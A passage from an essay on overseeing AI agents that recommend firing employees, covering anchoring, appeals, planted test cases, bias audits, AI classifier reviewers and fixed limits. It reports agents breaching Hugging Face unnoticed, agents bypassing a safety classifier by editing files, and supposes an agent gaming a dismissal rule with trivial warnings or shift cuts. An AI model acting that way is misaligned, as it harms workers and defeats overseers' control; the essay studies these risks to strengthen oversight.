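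Next, before seeing the recommendation, the reviewer writes down what they would do, so that it can't anchor them. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested this order with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw an AI's findings alongside each image. The others recorded a provisional diagnosis first and could revise it after seeing the AI's findings. The second group agreed with the AI less often and took no longer.

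They also agreed with the AI less when it was right. Since the AI was more accurate than they were, their independence led them to reject some good advice. They rarely changed their first diagnosis, and when they disagreed with the AI, they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion. A reviewer of dismissals could become just as attached to a first impression, so an employer should require a second opinion whenever the reviewer and the agent disagree.

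Gentler measures seem to do less. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions made people think more critically about an AI's suggestions, but they still tended to follow the wrong ones. *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) tested a workflow that divides a decision into visible steps. The workflow helped on hard tasks where the AI's advice was misleading, but the researchers suspect that the mental effort sometimes cancelled out the benefit. Adding more questions to a review form may therefore tire the reviewer without improving the review.

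Hiding the verdict is also difficult in practice. If reviewers only receive files on people the agent wants to dismiss, they will know the verdict before they open the file. The employer would have to mix in files on employees whom the agent proposed to warn or leave alone, which means more files to read.

### Before the decision takes effect

To judge whether a penalty is consistent, the reviewer needs the records of colleagues who did much the same thing, including those the agent never reported. Someone other than the agent should select these records by a fixed rule, such as everyone who has been late five or more times since January, because an agent that left a colleague out of its recommendation might also leave him out of the comparison. The evidence for this step is indirect. In the résumé experiments, no single choice revealed the bias, but it became obvious once researchers compared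 equivalent applicants. Someone has to search for the records, and the colleagues lose some privacy.

The employee should then get the full list of complaints and a few days to answer it. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), says that one purpose of such a reply is to let people supply information that the organisation missed. British law grants the right to reply after an automated decision, but for a dismissal, a reply is more useful beforehand, when the employer hasn't yet hired a replacement. The call workers in Allegheny County probably caught many of the tool's errors because they had heard from a caller, and an employee's explanation could help a reviewer in the same way. Waiting for the reply costs a few days' wages and means an anxious week for some people whom the reviewer would have cleared anyway.

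Reviewers can make little use of the authority to refuse a decision without time and support. The ICO expects them to have a manageable caseload and enough standing to influence senior managers. The employer should also decide in advance what happens when a reviewer can't resolve a question. An unconfirmed reference stopped Luna's hire, and under a similar rule an unconfirmed warning would stop a dismissal. That would also burden colleagues, who would have to cover for an unreliable workmate while somebody looked for the warning letter.

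### Appeals

A careful reviewer will still approve some unsound decisions, and the dismissed person often knows best what went wrong. Under the ICO's draft guidance, an organisation must act on a challenge to an automated decision within a month, or within three months for complex cases. A shop assistant can't easily wait that long without pay, so the employer should either hear the appeal before the job ends or keep paying until it has decided. Spot checks don't replace appeals, which the affected person can start without waiting for the organisation to pick their case.

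Appeals can also improve the system. CU Boulder's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study of ClueBot, a program that Wikipedia introduced in 2010 to remove vandalism. Editors objected when it overruled them. In response, its developers refined its rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its judgements. Its error rate fell over time, though it might have fallen anyway as the software matured. Wikipedia's editors also had advantages that a dismissed shop assistant lacks, since they could argue in public alongside many others, and anyone could restore a wrongly deleted edit.

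### Why the override rate is a poor measure

An employer that adopts all seven steps still needs to know whether its reviewers catch mistakes. The *override rate*, the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change, is the easiest figure to collect, but it is ambiguous.

Suppose two employers both report an override rate of 1%, because each one's reviewer overrode ten of 1,000 recommendations from an AI agent. At the first employer, the agent made ten unsound recommendations and the reviewer caught them all. At the second, the agent made 100, and the reviewer, who had stopped reading the files, sent back ten at random and caught perhaps one.

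The ICO expects organisations to log each override with the reviewer's reasons. The log helps because an auditor can check whether a reason such as "no written warning on file" was true. But it covers only the recommendations that the reviewer overrode, and the employer most needs to know about the unsound ones that the reviewer accepted.

### Planted test cases

An employer can measure what reviewers miss only if it knows beforehand which files are faulty, and the surest way to know is to plant the faults. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises in which an investigator secretly adds a mistake to an AI's advice and watches whether the user reports it. It compares these drills to the fake scam emails that companies send to their own staff. The ICO lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information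 as another option.

A perfect score proves less than it seems to. A reviewer who misses 10% of faults has a 0.9^30, or about 4%, chance of catching 30 in a row. If a reviewer catches every one of n planted faults, the highest miss rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 faults this gives 9.5%. The table adds other test sizes, and one case where the reviewer missed some.

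| Faults planted | Faults missed | Observed miss rate | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0% | 26% |
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% | 24% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |

These limits apply only to faults like the planted ones. A reviewer who catches 30 planted cases of dismissal for pregnancy hasn't shown that they would notice a missing warning. The test also needs files without faults, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every fault.

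Hunter and colleagues count someone as over-reliant only if they would have done better without the AI. To find that out, an employer could give other reviewers the same faulty file with the recommendation removed. If they miss the fault too, deference to the agent isn't the problem, and the employer should look at its records or its training.

Drills carry risks, so someone who knows about the planted file must be able to stop it before a real person loses a job. Hunter and colleagues note that surprise drills during normal work show how people really behave, while drills in a training room are safer but less realistic. They also warn that staff may grow anxious about being tricked or start rejecting good advice. Their paper is a proposal and doesn't test whether drills make reviewers better.

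In a shop with three employees, the reviewer would notice a file for a fictitious fourth. The shop would have to use altered files from elsewhere, and the reviewer would know they were a test, so the score would probably overstate how well they review real decisions.

### What only an audit can find

Even a reviewer who passed every test could miss unfairness that no single file contains. Suppose that 1,000 employees in each of two groups break the attendance rule in a year. The employer dismisses 60 from the first group and 30 from the second, and all 90 files contain real breaches and a proper warning. To see whether chance could explain the difference, an auditor divides it by its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference:

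z = (0.060 − 0.030) ÷ √(0.045 × 0.955 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 3.2

Here 0.045 is the dismissal rate for both groups together. If the employer treated the groups alike, a gap this large in either direction would appear in only about one audit in 800.

The gap is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it may have an innocent cause. Perhaps people in the first group were late more often, or worked the opening shifts. The auditor should compare employees with similar records and jobs, and read a sample of files with the outcomes hidden. If the gap remains, the employer has good reason to change the agent or its rules, but the auditor can't tell from the figures which of the 60 would have kept their jobs had they been in the other group.

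The audit also depends on the 1,910 rule-breakers who kept their jobs, whom a reviewer of dismissals never sees. The agent's records of them may be unreliable, as Luna's were about one employee's lateness. An agent that recorded lateness more consistently in one group than in the other would distort the comparison, so an auditor should count late arrivals from the door logs. The employer must also know which group each employee belongs to, and some employees won't want to say.

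According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers that automate recruitment to review the results for bias every month. Frequent reviews catch large problems early, but one month is often too short to reveal a gap like this one. If the same dismissals were spread evenly over the year, a single month would give a z of about 0.9, which could easily be chance. An employer that raised the alarm whenever a month's z passed the usual threshold of 1.96 would have at least one false alarm in nearly half of all years, even with a fair agent. The employer should keep a running total and set a stricter threshold.

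Small employers can't run this test. An auditor needs about 750 rule-breakers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a gap between 6% and 3%, but Andon Market had only three employees. The company that supplies the agent could pool results from many shops.

A small employer could instead run one case through the AI hundreds of times, changing only the employee's name, as Bertrand and Mullainathan did with résumés. This test is impossible with a human manager, who would remember the case, so it is an advantage of AI managers. It would reveal a bias triggered by names but not one that works through factors such as bus routes or childcare.

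### The case that human review cannot last

Andon Labs doubts that people can keep doing this. In its Y Combinator profile, the company writes, "Safety from humans in the loop is a mirage." In its launch post for the shop, quoted in blooloop's *Andon Market*, it predicted that "humans will not be able to stay in the loop" and that guarantees about people's livelihoods would become "intractable".

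AI agents can produce more than people can review. Andon Labs found it "unsustainable" to read everything its agents produced, even with only seven vending machines. Agents can also act faster than people can follow. In *When the machine should stop and call a human*, Bolling (2026) recounts how about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while breaking into the AI platform Hugging Face. The breach had lasted three days before OpenAI's security team realised that the company's own agents were responsible.

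The reviewer's attention also helps make the review a real check. Military Times' *The military’s fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that stopped so often for harmless errors that operators restarted it dozens or hundreds of times a day. When it malfunctioned seriously, one operator kept restarting it and gave a patient repeated overdoses.

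The agents may also become better than their reviewers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that Petersson expects AI to be smarter than humans within two or three years. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 dismissals and 1% are wrong, while a reviewer who judges each case independently is wrong 10% of the time. The reviewer will object to nine of the ten wrong dismissals and to 99 of the 990 correct ones, so only one objection in twelve will be right. Managers would soon learn to ignore the objections, and a sensible reviewer might stop raising them.

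Competition could push companies to give up careful reviews, because a shop that pays for them has higher costs than a rival that lets its agent decide. Lichtenberg also reports Petersson's view that the danger for established companies would come from new ones with almost no humans in them.

These arguments are strongest for decisions that an agent makes all day. Dismissals are rare. Andon Labs announced one in the shop's first four and a half months. If the whole procedure took three hours per dismissal, even the Baltimore warehouse that dismissed about 300 people in a year would need 900 hours, or roughly half of one person's working year. A reviewer who sees a few files a week also has less reason to click through them than someone who restarts a machine a hundred times a day.

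The argument from accuracy assumes that an objection reverses the decision. If an objection only triggers a second look, the employer in the example would re-examine 108 dismissals and could save nine people from losing their jobs unfairly, which seems worth the extra work. The argument also assumes that the reviewer knows nothing the agent doesn't. Hearing from the employee is meant to give the reviewer information that even a very accurate agent may lack, such as that the employee's bus no longer runs.

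Competition is a harder problem to solve, because a careful employer can't stop a careless one from undercutting it. A law can impose the same cost on both, as minimum wage laws do, but only if the authorities enforce it.

"Mirage" is therefore a fair description of review when someone approves hundreds of routine requests, but it is too strong for an occasional, well-prepared review. Andon Labs' reviewers have stopped a foolish email to MIT and a hire without references. The company develops alternatives to human review, which gives it an interest in claiming that such review is a mirage, though it may have chosen that work because it already believed this.

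### AI reviewers

Andon Labs' recruitment page at Y Combinator presents the alternative as safety protocols that align and control the models. One such protocol is review by another AI, and Anthropic's test of dangerous commands is good evidence for it. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while the testers blocked only six that the classifier let through. Adding the testers' refusals would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 of 1,053 (89.0%) to 943 (89.6%). The classifier also did as well late in a session as at the start.

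Those commands were clearly dangerous, but most unfair dismissals look ordinary, so ambiguous cases are the better comparison. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that in a stress test of 128 ambiguous scenarios, the same product missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many risky changes never reached the classifier because the agent made them by editing files. Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since its early versions, so the figure may be out of date.

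An AI reviewer can also lack the facts. Andon Labs has AI overseers watch its vending agents, but to save money it shows them only a short stretch of messages at a time, and they often can't verify an agent's claims. A second model later reads longer stretches of the history. Such an overseer could not have confirmed the disputed written warning unless someone gave it the personnel file, and even then it might share the agent's errors of judgement.

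An AI reviewer would be better used to search for what the recommendation leaves out, such as a colleague with a worse record, and report it to a person. It can read every file in the company, which would bore a human reviewer. The person still has to hear the employee's side and take responsibility for the decision.

### Fixed limits

A fixed limit blocks an action whatever the agent or the reviewer thinks of it. In auto mode, Anthropic's classifier is never supposed to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination. To send them, the user has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. An employer could similarly configure its systems to block any dismissal unless there is a dated warning and either the employee's written reply or proof that the employee had a week to send one.

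Fatigue doesn't weaken limits like these, and they would have settled the main doubt about Luna's case. They are less useful for judging whether a penalty is too harsh. They also need upkeep. Anthropic calls its sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what an agent can reach, safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure it for each new capability. An agent may also adapt to a limit. If it can't recommend dismissal without a warning on file, it may start issuing warnings for trivial lapses so that it can recommend dismissal later.

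### Keeping some decisions human

An employer could also let the agent collect attendance records but leave the dismissal decision to a manager. Bolling, who runs a technology company, argues that businesses should decide which decisions stay human, and when a person needs to be involved rather than just notified. The manager would then have no recommendation to anchor on and couldn't blame the agent for the result. But the employee would depend on the manager's own prejudices and patience, which many companies hope to escape by using AI.

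A human decision can also turn into a rubber stamp without anyone intending it. Most of the employers whose recruitment the ICO examined believed their software only supported human decisions, but the ICO found that in practice they were often letting it decide, as with the applicants marked red. To avoid this, the manager would have to look at the attendance records of employees the agent had not flagged. Otherwise, the agent would still be choosing whom to consider for dismissal.

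The rule must also cover decisions that amount to a dismissal. An agent that isn't allowed to fire a shop assistant but controls the rota can cut her to one shift a week and wait for her to resign.
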